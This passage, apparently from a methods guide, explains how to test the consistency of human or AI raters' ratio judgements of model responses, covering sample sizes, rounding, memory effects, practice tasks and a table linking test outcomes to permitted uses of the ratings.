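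| Largest factor tolerated | Answers typically vary by a factor of 1.16 | Answers typically vary by a factor of 1.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 64 | 255 |
| 1.25 | 12 | 47 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 15 |

The smallest numbers are too low, because a few triangles give a poor estimate of the variation. Each triangle takes three judgements, so 47 triangles take 141. Five responses give ten triangles from only ten judgements, but the triangles share judgements, so they amount to only six independent checks. The developer can simulate raters with a known W and realistic variation, run the planned analysis on them, and see how often they pass.

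Testing the four-item rule takes more work. Each check uses four judgements instead of three, which raises the number of checks needed from 47 to about 62, or 248 judgements in total. The developer also has to find responses with matching ratios, unless a ladder supplies them.

Averaging D over many triangles could hide violations in opposite directions. In Fagot's data the errors ran mainly one way, so the average is a reasonable place to start, but it would still be wise to check small and large ratios separately. A high correlation between the two sides of the triangle rule doesn't rule out violations. In one set of angle judgements the correlation was 0.98, yet the violations were highly significant.

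At a minute each, 141 judgements take more than two hours. That much testing is reasonable for a rater who will supply thousands of ratings, but not for someone hired for an afternoon. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) estimates that having human experts repeat its consistency checks would cost about $82,000 and take 100 days. AI graders are much cheaper to test, and they can answer each question in a fresh session.

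### Round numbers, memory and practice

Rounding can make an accurate rater fail the test. If the invented rater used only whole numbers, their 2 could stand for anything up to 2.5 and their 3 for anything up to 3.5. The product could then be as high as 8.75, while their 9 could stand for as little as 8.5. These ranges overlap slightly, so rounding could explain the failed triangle. The developer should invite raters to use decimals, and should count a violation only if it is too large for rounding to explain.

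Memory has the opposite effect, because a rater who recalls saying "twice" and "three times" can work out that the next answer should be six. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* avoided this problem in its human baseline by giving the two orders of a pair to different people. That won't work here because each person has their own W.

Langsford and colleagues distracted people between the two rounds by having them look for the one difference between two flickering photographs. They also changed the order of the sentences. For ratios, a gap of several days is safer. The rater should judge other sets in between and have no notes or calculator.

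Practice on line lengths can show whether a rater has understood the task. Langsford and colleagues gave people a reference line labelled 100 and had them estimate other lines, with feedback, until each answer was within 30 of the correct one. They varied the lengths to avoid encouraging round numbers. But a fixed allowance of 30 is too generous for short lines, since someone could call a line of 25 "55" and still pass. An allowance of, say, 15% of the correct answer would treat all lengths alike.

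Lines are also useful as a control. If a rater breaks the triangle rule for both lines and responses, the problem may be how they handle numbers. If they break it only for responses, the problem is more likely to be how they judge the text. In either case, the developer cannot apply a correction from lines to responses, because W changes with the task.

### From test results to permitted uses

The developer should set the margins, and decide what each outcome will lead to, before seeing any results. Otherwise the developer could too easily excuse a rater whose numbers happen to favour the preferred model. If a result is undecided, the developer should run more trials or choose a use further down the table.

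| Test outcome for one rater | Permitted use of the numbers |
|---|---|
| Repeats are stable, and the reverse, triangle and four-item rules hold within the margins | Face value: treat "six times" as a ratio of six. The power of ψ is still unknown, so take logarithms before using the numbers as rewards |
| The four-item rule holds and the triangle rule fails, but one W predicts the rater's answers on new sets | Corrected: replace each stated ratio p with W(p), for this rater and this task only |
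| The triangle rule fails by the same factor for small and large ratios, and all responses to a prompt share one standard | Logs: use the logarithms of the uncorrected ratios to that standard |
| The four-item rule fails, or no W predicts new answers, but the order is stable and agrees with the rater's choices | Order only: train on which response is better and ignore by how much |
| Repeats are unstable even in order, or the ratios often contradict the rater's own choices | Discard the numbers, after checking whether the question was unclear |
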